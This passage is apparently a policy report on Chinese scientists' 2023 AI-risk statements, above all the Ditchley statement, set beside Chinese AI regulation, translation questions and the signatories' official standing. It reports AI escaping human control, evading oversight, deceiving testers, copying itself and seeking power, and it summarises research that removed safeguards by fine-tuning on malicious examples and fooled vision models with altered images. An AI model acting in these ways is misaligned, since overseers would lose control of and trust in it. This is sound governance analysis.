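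The *Science* version, published in May 2024, described the same danger but proposed more specific remedies. It called for developers of frontier AI to present safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. It also proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed, so that governments would not have to decide in advance how fast AI would progress.

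Later evidence bears mainly on the third step. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported growing evidence by June 2025 that AI had abilities that could undermine control, including autonomous planning and evading oversight, but too few of them for an actual loss of control. That judgement covers only the models of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that loss of control requires both the necessary abilities and their use against human control, by design or through a technical fault.

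### What Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin said themselves

Yao and Zhang may each believe some parts of the consensus paper more than others, so their own remarks are worth comparing with it. The fullest account of Yao's thinking in 2023 comes from a conversation with Stuart Russell at a conference in Beijing on 10 June, which Wallstreetcn reported in *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). The article's English reads like a machine translation, so the exact wording is uncertain.

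Yao said that people had to solve their own problems before considering how to control AI. He wanted to know how to stop people from building powerful machines that sacrifice others for their makers' personal goals. He said that nobody should assume machines are fair. A machine may try to change how people behave or, more accurately, its owner may want to change them and hide that intention in a complicated program. He thought the present was an important time to agree on how to govern AI, before anyone created AGI and an arms race began.

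In these remarks, Yao mostly described danger from an AI's owner, which Bengio calls malicious use. Russell, on the same stage, warned that humans might lose control of their future as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans. Four months later, Yao put his name to a paper about that risk. He may have changed his mind, or his June remarks may have covered only part of what he thought.

Yao was not gloomy about AI. In July he told CGTN (*Exclusive interview with Turing Award laureate Chi-Chih Yao*, 2023) that embodied AGI, meaning general AI in a physical body, was the next step after large language models, and that American restrictions on chip exports would not hold back computing hardware in China. When the Ditchley statement appeared in October, his comment in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's release was about working together as a global community for safe progress, and he did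 not explain why AI might be dangerous.

Zhang Ya-Qin spoke more often. On 19 May, eleven days before the May statement, CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else* (2023) reported his view that nations should put the safety of AI ahead of technical and industrial advances. On 8 June he hosted two other signers of the May statement, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger of Cambridge. According to his institute's summary, Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023), all three men warned that nobody fully understands why AI works, so nobody can reliably predict what it will do. They said this may be acceptable in a chatbot that answers questions but would be catastrophic in a system that controlled nuclear weapons. They also said that profit-seeking companies were developing AI much faster than anyone was making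 it safe. Zhang himself offered the principles "Responsive, Resilient, and Responsible" and called for placing ethics above technology.

Zhang sounded different on 27 June at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin. According to the transcript, Tsinghua AIR's *AI Era to Instill More Confidence in Entrepreneurs, Researchers, and Enterprises* (2023), he called ChatGPT a pathway towards AGI and the first software to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. He also praised the almost one hundred Chinese companies that had entered the field in about six months. He turned to danger only at the end, saying that putting large models into phones, robots and other devices would connect the information world to the physical and biological worlds and bring many safety problems. Four weeks earlier, he had signed the same sentence as Zeng, who saw no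 intelligence in ChatGPT at all.

Sixth Tone reported that Zhang called in late November for 10% of capital to go to AI safety. This was much less than the third of research budgets he had twice endorsed in October, although the two shares are of different totals.

Both men have since been more explicit. In 2024 remarks that Tsinghua AIR published in Chinese, Zhang listed three risks. AI could spread false information, such as imitations of American presidential candidates. It could do great harm in the physical and biological worlds if it went out of control or fell into the wrong hands. It could also pose a risk to human survival comparable to nuclear weapons and pandemics, a comparison that repeats the May 2023 statement. He did not explain how this third risk would come about.

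Yao gave a reason in July 2025, when he told the news service Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected. Jin (2025) reported in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that he thought safety all the more critical because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Nobody can yet prove anything about how a large AI model will behave that is comparable to the proof that a sorting program will always put a list in the right order.

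## The Ditchley Park meeting and what its statement demanded

The last of the 2023 texts, a page of demands on governments and AI developers, came out of the three-day meeting that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had convened with Bengio and Russell. Some of the demands resembled Chinese internet regulation.

### The meeting

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, organised and facilitated the meeting, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were Russell's research group at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, which brings people together for frank talks across political divides.

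More than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, the United States, Britain, Canada and continental Europe attended. The release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI attributes the warning to "the expert attendees", which gives the impression that everyone agreed. But according to the Chinese account from Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, only some of those present (部分与会者) signed. The published list has 19 names, so at least two participants did not sign. Neither account identifies them or gives their reasons.

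They need not have disagreed with the text. Ditchley was a track-two dialogue, where experts from different countries talk unofficially and cannot bind their governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published the day the statement appeared, gave general advice to organisers of such meetings. Fynn Heide had signed the Ditchley statement and was its press contact. The paper recommended that participants be free to repeat what they heard but not who said it. It also suggested that organisers might name only some participants publicly, because anonymity lowers the political risk of attending, while public names make the event more credible. This advice does not describe what happened at Ditchley, but it gives an ordinary reason why someone might attend and stay off the list.

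The four signatories from mainland China made up about a fifth of the list, a far larger share than on the May statement. Another five worked at American universities and three at Canadian ones. No signatory listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an affiliation, although most of the demands would apply to companies like these.

Zhang HongJiang probably had the closest ties of any signatory to a laboratory that trained large models. Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as one of the leading developers of frontier AI. Zhang appears on the English list as the academy's chairman, but Tsinghua AIR calls him an adviser to it, so it is unclear how much say he had over its models by then.

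FAR.AI said the meeting's purpose was to prevent worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". The joint statement uses the broader term existential risk and does not contain the word "extinction".

### The dangers the signatories described

The signatories first warned about misuse. They said people could easily bypass the safety filters on existing systems, and that frontier AI might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They then warned of a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether.

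The last, less familiar danger on their list is that even "aligned AI systems" could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. An aligned system does what its designers intend, so this harm could occur even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment. The statement gives no mechanism, though the October paper's argument about competitive pressure to delegate would supply one.

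Research from China that autumn supported the claim about filters. Concordia AI reported on a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, which retrained open-source language models on only 100 malicious examples. The retraining took one hour on a single graphics processor and made the models produce harmful content, though they stayed useful for ordinary tasks. A group led by Zhu Jun of Tsinghua altered images to fool models that can read pictures. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, and 22% of the time against Google's Bard. These results show that safeguards were weak in 2023, but they provide little evidence about whether future systems would escape control, as the signatories asserted without argument.

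### What China already regulated

Scientists from several countries made the demands, which were meant for governments everywhere. China, unusually, already had binding rules that resembled some of the demands.

At the end of 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, which took effect in March 2022. Under Article 24, a company must file its algorithm with the regulator if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it can sway opinion or move people to act. Within ten working days of launch, the company must submit details including the type of algorithm and its own assessment of it. If the papers are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which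 the company must display. The company must also carry out a security assessment.

The same regulator and six others then issued rules for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) dates the final rules to 10 July 2023. These *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August and applied the same two duties, filing and security assessment, to generative services with the same kind of public influence. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, called these duties the core regulatory requirements for such products. They also reported that on 31 July a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services. The apps lacked licences required by China's earlier rules on synthetic media.

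Chinese regulators could therefore keep a product off the market, but they were mostly concerned with the content it might produce. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes that the assessments in the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes aimed to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's economic and social rights. Within days of the Ditchley statement, Concordia AI wrote that China had similar policies on registration and security reviews, but that they did not focus on the safety of frontier AI.

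### Registration and monitoring

The signatories recommended that governments require registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability threshold, so that governments could see risks as they emerged. The requirement would also cover open-source copies, which people can download and run themselves, and derivatives, which are modified versions of a model.

The experiment with 100 malicious examples shows why derivatives matter. The retrained models were not noticeably more capable than the originals, but were more dangerous because their safeguards were gone. If only the original developer had to register, a government would know only about the safe version.

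The signatories did not say where to set the capability threshold or how to measure capability. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so they may not know beforehand whether they must register its "creation". The treaty letter of the same month proposed a limit on computation instead, which a developer can calculate in advance. The statement also leaves unclear who would register an open-source model once thousands of people had copied it. Read literally, the requirement to register "use" would apply to each person using a copy.

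Chinese filing worked differently. A company with a modest chatbot that reached a million people would have to file, but a laboratory that trained a far stronger model and kept it for its own research would not, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Ditchley rule would cover the laboratory but might well not cover the chatbot. Neither set of Chinese rules mentions open-source models or requires users to register.

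The signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power in one or a few places, so monitoring data centres gives a government some chance of noticing an unregistered developer. The statement does not define a large data centre or specify whether officials should watch electricity use, chip purchases or the training runs themselves. It also does not define an incident, which might include both a chatbot giving bad medical advice and a model copying itself to another server.

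China's Interim Measures mention computing power only to encourage companies to share it and use it more efficiently. They do not require companies to report large training runs. Article 14 does require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and tell the authorities. This is a form of incident reporting, but it covers only unlawful output. The article would not require a company to report that a model had deceived its testers unless the deception also broke the law.

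### Independent audits

The signatories wanted governments to require developers of frontier models to undergo independent third-party audits of their information security and model safety. Information security matters because anyone who steals a model can run it without its owner's safeguards. Developers would also have to give the authorities comprehensive risk assessments, their policies for managing risk and, most unusually, predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release.

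Those predictions would test both the model and the developer's understanding of it. If a company predicts that its model will refuse to help with a biological weapon and the auditors then get help from it, the authorities learn that the model is unsafe and that the company misjudged it. The signatories did not specify who would choose and pay the auditors, or what would happen after a bad result.

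Chinese providers had to assess their own algorithms, but the rules did not require an independent auditor. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, officials could inspect a service and require its provider to explain how its algorithms worked and the source, scale and labelling of its training data. In October 2023 it was not yet settled what a security assessment had to examine. Jia Kai, a scholar of public administration at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes that a February 2024 technical document was the first national one to set out what these assessments should cover, and that it was not compulsory.

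However, on 11 October, a week before the Ditchley meeting, China's national committee for information security standards published draft requirements with numerical tests. According to Concordia AI's summary, a provider or testing institution would check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% would have to pass. It would also put 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers would have to pass. The draft listed 31 risks, mostly in categories such as content that violates socialist core values, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

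By this standard, a model could answer 100 of the 1,000 questions unacceptably and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive text, but it would make little sense for the dangers the Ditchley signatories had in mind, since a system that tried to escape control in one test out of ten would be alarming. Concordia AI thought the method might later extend to frontier risks if policymakers wanted, but a different pass mark would be needed.

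### Red lines and proof of safety

The most drastic proposal was to set clear red lines for AI behaviour or capability. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to terminate it immediately, "including all copies", through rapid and safe shutdown procedures. Governments would cooperate to build and preserve the ability to do this.

The statement does not specify any red lines, who should draw them, who should decide that a system has crossed one, or what makes a shutdown safe. A hospital that relied on the system, for instance, might need time to switch to something else. The second meeting in the series, in Beijing in March 2024, proposed some red lines. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the proposed prohibitions, which cover systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their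 creators, among others.

The phrase "including all copies" is the hardest to put into practice. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. Once it has published the model for download, nobody knows where all the copies are, and people who mean harm have no reason to hand theirs over. Registering open-source copies would help authorities find some of them. The signatories did not propose banning open-source release, but a developer who had to guarantee the shutdown of every copy could hardly publish a model.

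Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, Chinese regulators could order a company to suspend its service if it refused to correct a violation or if the case was serious. The 2021 provisions add fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for several kinds of breach. Suspension takes a service away from the public but leaves the model intact on the company's computers. The trigger also differs, because a company becomes liable by breaking a rule. A dangerous ability that produced no illegal content and broke no other law would not be enough.

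Finally, the signatories placed the burden of proof on developers, who "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. Developers would have to do this before deployment and, for the most advanced models, also during training. A developer that could not show this would have to stop.

Nobody in 2023 had a reliable way to provide such proof, and the signatories acknowledged that adequate safety would take "immense research progress". Taken strictly, the demand could halt frontier development until the research caught up. Russell accepted this consequence, saying in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's release that developers who could not show safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Bengio wanted the demonstration before training began, earlier than the statement required. Neither Chinese convener went that far in his comment.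 Zhang Ya-Qin called on governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research and engineering.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the Ditchley demand was a set of trial rules on ethics reviews of scientific research. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments issued them in October, to take effect on 1 December. According to Concordia AI, the rules provided for independent experts to review certain kinds of AI before development started, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. As in the Ditchley demand, the reviewers would be independent and would act before the system existed. But researchers would have to satisfy a panel about ethical risks and how they would reduce them, not show that a system could never cross a fixed limit. Concordia AI noted that Chinese regulations rarely reached into research and development,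 and that much would depend on enforcement.

### One third for safety

The signatories called on leading AI developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to AI safety, and on government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profits "in at least the same proportion". These commitments would be voluntary, whereas registration and audits would be required by law.

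How much a company must raise safety spending to reach one third of its AI research and development budget depends on whether it cuts other AI work. Suppose it spends $900 million a year on AI research and development, of which $90 million, or 10%, goes to safety. If its total budget stays the same, it must raise safety spending to $300 million and cut other AI work from $810 million to $600 million. If it doesn't cut the other work, it must raise safety spending to $405 million, which brings the total to $1,215 million.

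The wording for governments allows two readings. The one-third share for safety and governance could apply to an agency's whole AI research budget or only to the part that goes to universities and non-profits. For an agency that spends $300 million on AI research, including $120 million at universities and non-profits, the first reading would require $100 million and the second $40 million. Concordia AI took the first reading.

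The larger uncertainty is what counts as safety work. Making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably might reduce accidents and make the product more attractive to customers. A company that counted all such work could reach one third without changing much. The October paper's category, "safety and ethical use", is broader still.

Chinese rules contained no spending quota. The closest requirement, Article 7 of the 2021 provisions, is that companies have specialist staff and technical support in proportion to the scale of their service. A company could meet it with content reviewers. Concordia AI called the idea of a fixed percentage powerful, and expected the Chinese conveners' standing to make the statement's proposals more appealing in China.

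The remaining requests were vaguer. The signatories wanted an "international coordination process" for advanced AI and a global network of institutions for AI safety and governance. They did not say who should convene the process, who should join it or whether its decisions would be binding.

Many of these ideas were already circulating in the West. Guest and colleagues suggested that such dialogues might discuss licences for the largest training runs, safety evaluations before release and the tracking of computing clusters, ideas they took mainly from two papers published earlier in 2023. The release does not identify who drafted the Ditchley statement, so it is unclear from the overlap how much the Chinese participants contributed. Because of the overlap, their signatures are better evidence of agreement with an existing programme than of a distinct Chinese one.

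### The English and Chinese texts

The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement in English and Chinese above a single list of signatories. It did not say which version would prevail if they differed. Tsinghua AIR put the Chinese first but introduced the English as the "original text" (英文原文), which suggests that the Chinese is a translation. The two versions match closely for most of their length. The table lists the differences that affect the meaning, with a literal rendering of the Chinese.

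| English text | Chinese text | Literal rendering |
|---|---|---|
| "may pose an existential risk" | 将……构成生存性风险 | will pose a risk to survival |
| "global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | common interest of the whole world |
| "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" | 必须……证明……以获得监管机构的批准 | must prove, in order to obtain regulators' approval |
| "demonstrably aligned" | 明确地……相对齐 | clearly aligned |
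| "appropriate norms and values" | 社会规范与价值观 | social norms and values |
| "unacceptable risks" | 不可容忍的风险 | intolerable risks |

The first difference is in the concluding sentence, which makes the statement's central claim. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in Chinese they believe that it will (将). The Chinese still does not predict a catastrophe, but it presents the existence of the risk as certain. The translation keeps the English hedges everywhere else, using 可能 ("may" or "possibly") in the warnings about terrorists, the loss of human control and harm to institutions.

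In economics, a "public good" is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as clean air. Private companies tend to supply too little of such goods because people can benefit without paying, so calling AI safety a public good is an argument for government funding. "Common interest" means only that everyone benefits. The Chinese text still calls for public and private investment and for wide sharing of advances in safety. The Chinese version of the statement from the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, uses the standard economic term, 全球公共产品, as IDAIS quotes it.

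The passage on red lines reads more strictly in Chinese. "Should" becomes "must", and the developer needs the regulator's approval (批准), a word that Chinese officials use for formal permission. The Chinese reads like a description of a licensing system, while the English would let a developer satisfy a regulator without one. The two versions may also cover different models. In English, "for the most advanced models" may limit only the checks during training, so every system would need a demonstration before release. In Chinese, the limit more naturally applies to both the checks and the demonstration.

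The Chinese version's demand on alignment is weaker. The English requires that advanced systems be "demonstrably" aligned with their designer's intent, so someone must be able to show that they are. The Chinese uses 明确地, which means "clearly" or "explicitly". The English also refers to "appropriate" values without saying whose they are, while the Chinese specifies the values of society.

The last row matters least, but it has caused some confusion. Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) translated the Chinese sentence back into English and quoted the signatories as warning of "intolerable risks", a phrase not in the English statement. The opening sentence is the statement's best known, and the IDAIS website now has a different Chinese version of it, which uses 不可接受 ("unacceptable").

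A claim that Yao or Zeng said AI "will" pose an existential risk is accurate as a reference to the Chinese text but not as a quotation from the English, though both men's names appear under each version.

### One word for safety and security

The table leaves out the most troublesome word, *anquan* (安全), because the Chinese is the same whether it is translated as "safety" or "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. Chinese speakers rely on context to tell the two meanings apart. Under the Ditchley statement, for example, auditors are to evaluate "information security and model safety", which in Chinese is 信息安全和模型安全, with *anquan* used for both.

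Sheehan writes that the ambiguity blurs the line between the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad and a much wider range of concerns in China, from the cybersecurity of AI models to control of politically sensitive content. Some analysts write "safety/security" when the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

Translators have used both "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese word in the title of one document. The Chinese national standard that grew out of the work on assessments has an official English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published its translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET also translated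 an earlier draft, under the title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. In a note to that version, the translator explained that the word could mean either and that the translation would use "safety" in most places. An English reader could easily take the two titles for different standards on different subjects.

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative raises the same translation problem. The official English, as reproduced in the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese phrase is 发展和安全并重, which also appears in Article 3 of the Interim Measures. A reader of only the English versions would think that the scientists at Ditchley wanted safety while the government wanted security, but all three documents use the same Chinese word,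 安全.

安全 does not mean the same thing in the Ditchley statement and the Interim Measures. The Ditchley statement discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, so a careful Chinese reader would understand 人工智能安全 there as AI safety in roughly the English sense. The Interim Measures deal with services that influence public opinion. China already required 安全评估 of AI in 2023, and "safety assessments" is a fair translation, but the assessments did not test for most of what worried the Ditchley signatories.

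The ambiguity matters most for the one-third commitment, because the statement does not define safety research in either language. A Chinese company could plausibly count defending its servers against hackers and filtering forbidden content as 人工智能安全研究, "AI *anquan* research". An English-speaking company would have to stretch the word "safety" further to do the same.

### How the Financial Times reported it

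The Financial Times covered the statement just before the Bletchley summit, and Western readers often learned of the demands from its report. The report correctly described the mandatory registration, audits and shutdown procedures, but three of its other details do not match the statement's English text.

The newspaper wrote that, according to the statement, advanced AI "will" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. This matches the Chinese version, but the English version has "may". The newspaper also reported a call for an "international regulatory body". Both versions call only for a coordination process (协调过程), which might only mean regular meetings between governments, and the regulators who would check developers' proof could all be national. The proposal for an international commission came from the treaty letter.

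The third detail is the share of research budgets for safety. The Financial Times gave it as 30 per cent, but the text has one third in both English and Chinese (三分之一). For the company with a $900 million budget, the newspaper's figure would mean $270 million for safety, $30 million less than the signatories asked for.

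## How far the signatories spoke for the Chinese state

None of the seven signatories had authority to speak for the Chinese government in 2023. But several advised it, and all worked at institutions that the state runs or backs, so foreign readers had some reason to wonder whether the signatories were expressing their own views or the government's.

### Degrees of official standing

Official standing can mean authority or access. A person has authority if their government is answerable for what they say on its behalf, and access if officials ask for their advice. A professor may advise ministers for years without having the authority to commit them to anything.

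| Standing in 2023 | Who | For whom he could speak |
|---|---|---|
| Government delegate | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | The Chinese government |
| Member of a ministry's expert committee | Xue Lan (chair), Zeng Yi, Gao Qiqi | Himself; the committee speaks through its published documents |
| Head of an institute at a state university | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Himself and, on academic business, his institute |
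| Chair of a state-backed laboratory | Zhang HongJiang | Himself and, on its business, the laboratory |
| Junior academic | Zhan Xianyuan | Himself |

Wu Zhaohui (吴朝晖) signed none of the scientists' texts and is in the table for comparison. He was China's lead delegate at the Bletchley summit and belonged to the Party group, the Communist Party body that leads his ministry, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. He had been an AI researcher at a leading Chinese university, as Sheehan notes, but his authority at Bletchley came from his post, not his academic career.

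The Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee is harder to classify. Sheehan identifies Xue as its chair. Gao also sat on it, and Singer and colleagues (2025) list Zeng as a member. The committee's best-known document is a set of ethical norms from 2021, which Sheehan calls a form of soft law that did not necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership. If so, there is even less reason to assume that a statement one member signed on his own represented those views.

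The ministry is also only one part of the Chinese state. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, an interview by Colville (2024) for the China Media Project, Sheehan said that before ChatGPT no other part of the state had referred to people losing control of AI. The internet regulator, which wrote most of the binding rules, was concerned with managing public opinion. Even a committee member who faithfully passed on his ministry's worries would therefore not have been speaking for the regulator.

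Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin headed institutes and had no seat on the committee, according to published accounts of its membership. Their access came from their reputations. Sheehan says academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States because they tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives are less eager or less able to shape public debate. He told Colville that Yao was among the computer scientists officials listened to most, but that outsiders have to infer whether Yao's warnings reach the leadership. Sheehan had never seen Yao's name in a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, although he would not be surprised if Yao gave briefings at that level. The only full session on AI he mentioned was in 2018, and the speaker was Gao Wen of Peking University, who is not one of the seven.

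Zhang HongJiang's laboratory had government backing, which gave officials an interest in its work. When Colville asked what China's leaders understood about AI, Sheehan named Zhang, among others, as the head of a state-sponsored laboratory. Zhan, an assistant professor, had the least standing of the seven.

All three committee members put their names to a text that mentions extinction. Zeng signed the May statement, and Xue and Gao co-authored the October paper. Advising a ministry evidently did not stop Chinese academics from using the word in public.

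Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one" and unofficial talks between experts "track two". In a track-two dialogue like Ditchley, experts can discuss ideas their governments are not ready to accept, and governments can then use or ignore the results. The Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that the attendees hoped to "inform intergovernmental processes".

The boundary is less clear for former officials. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, according to Singer and colleagues. She cannot commit the foreign ministry, but the Americans have good reason to think she knows its views. She did not sign the Ditchley statement, and none of the four mainland scientists who signed it had held a comparable post.

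### Zeng Yi and Zhang Jun at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023, Zeng and China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, both spoke about AI at a Security Council meeting. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting and invited Zeng and Jack Clark of Anthropic under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules, which lets the Council hear people it considers competent to give it information.

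The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) lists Zeng under the name of his institute and Zhang under the name of his country. Zeng offered the Council his "personal view". Zhang thanked Zeng and Clark together and said their insights could help "us" understand AI, which is how a government's representative addresses outside experts. The state-run China Daily (2023) made the same distinction, reporting that Zhang put forward "China's five principles" and that Professor Zeng was one of the briefers.

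Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, for the reasons he had published in June. Zhang came closest to this when he said that AI must not run away from people "like a wild horse". He wanted the international community to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that humankind could press "the pause button at critical moments". He described a loss of control but not its consequences. The only threat to international peace that he called significant was misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists. He did not mention extinction, superintelligence or nuclear weapons, all of which Zeng discussed.

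Zhang wanted a pause button so that people could stop a system in an emergency, whereas the pause letter Zeng had signed called for laboratories to stop training the strongest models immediately, before any emergency.

The two men agreed on some points. Zeng said AI should never make life-and-death decisions for humans, and Zhang wanted to prevent "autonomous machine killing". Both wanted the United Nations to have a central role. Zeng's phrase "a shared future for all" also resembles the official slogan Zhang used, "a community of a shared future for humankind". But an academic can borrow his government's vocabulary out of habit or tact, so the resemblance is poor evidence that officials had approved Zeng's briefing.

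Much of Zhang's speech was about matters that Zeng left out. Zhang asked for equal access to AI for developing countries and accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony, forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the progress of others. Zeng did not criticise any countries. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. Zhang did not take up the suggestion, but said the Council could study the use of AI in conflicts.

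Zhang, China's ambassador, did not mention extinction, but neither did the British and American representatives. His silence does not mean that China rejected what Zeng, the Chinese scientist, had said before him. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister did raise the subject, saying that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, countries should negotiate a treaty to govern it. Zhang went less far than that, and much less far than Zeng.

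This distinction is easy to miss when statements from China appear side by side. MIRI listed quotations from "the Chinese government and prominent figures" together, with Zeng's warning of extinction a few lines below Zhang Jun's remark about a wild horse. The heading is accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that both men spoke for Beijing.

### Who represented China at Bletchley Park

Concordia AI counted Wu as the Chinese government's representative at the Bletchley summit, and the people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI itself as non-governmental. Before the summit, a British newspaper had called Zeng a key representative of Beijing, which was wrong if "representative" means someone who can state the government's position.

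The British hosts similarly classified the Chinese Academy of Sciences separately from the Chinese government. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, puts China under governments and the Academy under academia and civil society. The list for the next summit, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), also separates them. Neither list gives personal names, so they do not show whom the Academy sent, but they do show that the hosts did not regard its representatives as part of the Chinese government's delegation.

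The hosts' categories come from countries where academies are more independent of the state. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution under the State Council, China's cabinet, and Zeng also advised a ministry. The newspaper would have been right to call him a well-connected adviser.

Wu's remarks were much closer to official documents than anything Zeng or Yao said that year. He told the opening session on 1 November that countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use AI", in the official translation quoted by Reuters. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier, contains nearly the same sentence. Wu also called for people to keep control of AI, and Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, used this as its headline in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). *China calls for AI safety cooperation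 at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, emphasised his call for developing countries to have more say in AI governance.

China's attendance at the summit is weaker evidence of alarm about AI than it may seem. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would make the rules for AI without them. The summit's declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and signing kept China involved in international talks on AI whether or not its leaders shared the concerns in the text. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, called China's signature "a good start", according to Concordia AI.

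### Human control and extinction in the official texts

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on the morning of 18 October, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). He was opening a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The Ditchley meeting opened the same day. The overlap is probably a coincidence, because governments must have planned such a large diplomatic gathering long before.

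The table compares the official Chinese positions of 2023 with the texts that the scientists signed or delivered.

| Text | Who stood behind it | Wording on control | Gravest outcome mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun's speech, July | Chinese government | Prevent "risks beyond human control" | A significant threat to peace from terrorist misuse |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October | Chinese government | AI "always remains under human control" | "Unpredictable risks" |
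| Bletchley Declaration, November | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | "Human oversight"; "issues of control" | "Catastrophic" harm |
| May statement | Its individual signers | None | Extinction |
| Zeng's briefing, July | Zeng | Human control of AI-enabled weapons | Extinction |
| October paper | Its 24 authors | People may irreversibly lose control | Extinction |
| Ditchley statement, October | Its 19 signatories | AI may "escape human control altogether" | Existential risk |

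No official text in the table mentions extinction or existential risk. Both of China's own texts use the phrase "human control", as do Zeng's briefing and the Ditchley statement, but the Bletchley Declaration does not.

The shared phrase is weak evidence of shared beliefs. Party leaders had asked for years for AI to be "controllable", and Sheehan writes that the context suggested they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology more than the safety of the systems themselves. The Initiative contains both ideas. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text, the government wants AI to be "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", and separately asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This second request is about people controlling machines and resembles what the Ditchley scientists wanted. The committee that Xue chaired had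 used nearly the same words in its 2021 norms, so officials already had the phrase available in 2023.

The government's call for AI to "always" be under human control was stronger than most of the language in the Ditchley statement. But the government also asked for more explainable systems and more accurate data in the same sentence. It did not say what should happen to a developer that lost control, whereas the Ditchley signatories wanted operators to shut the system down.

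The two October texts also both express concern about terrorists misusing AI and call for international cooperation. The Chinese government also proposed testing and assessing AI by level of risk, which could lead to something like the audits the scientists demanded.

The signatories and the Chinese government differed most on open-source AI. The government wanted countries to make AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". The Ditchley signatories wanted developers to register open-source copies of powerful models and, if a model crossed a red line, to terminate every copy. The two aims are compatible for weak models but conflict for the strongest ones, since nobody can recall published copies. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang published their demand on 31 October. The next day at Bletchley, Wu repeated the Initiative's call to share AI knowledge and technology.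 If the four had been speaking for the state, they probably would not have taken a position that its delegate was about to undercut.

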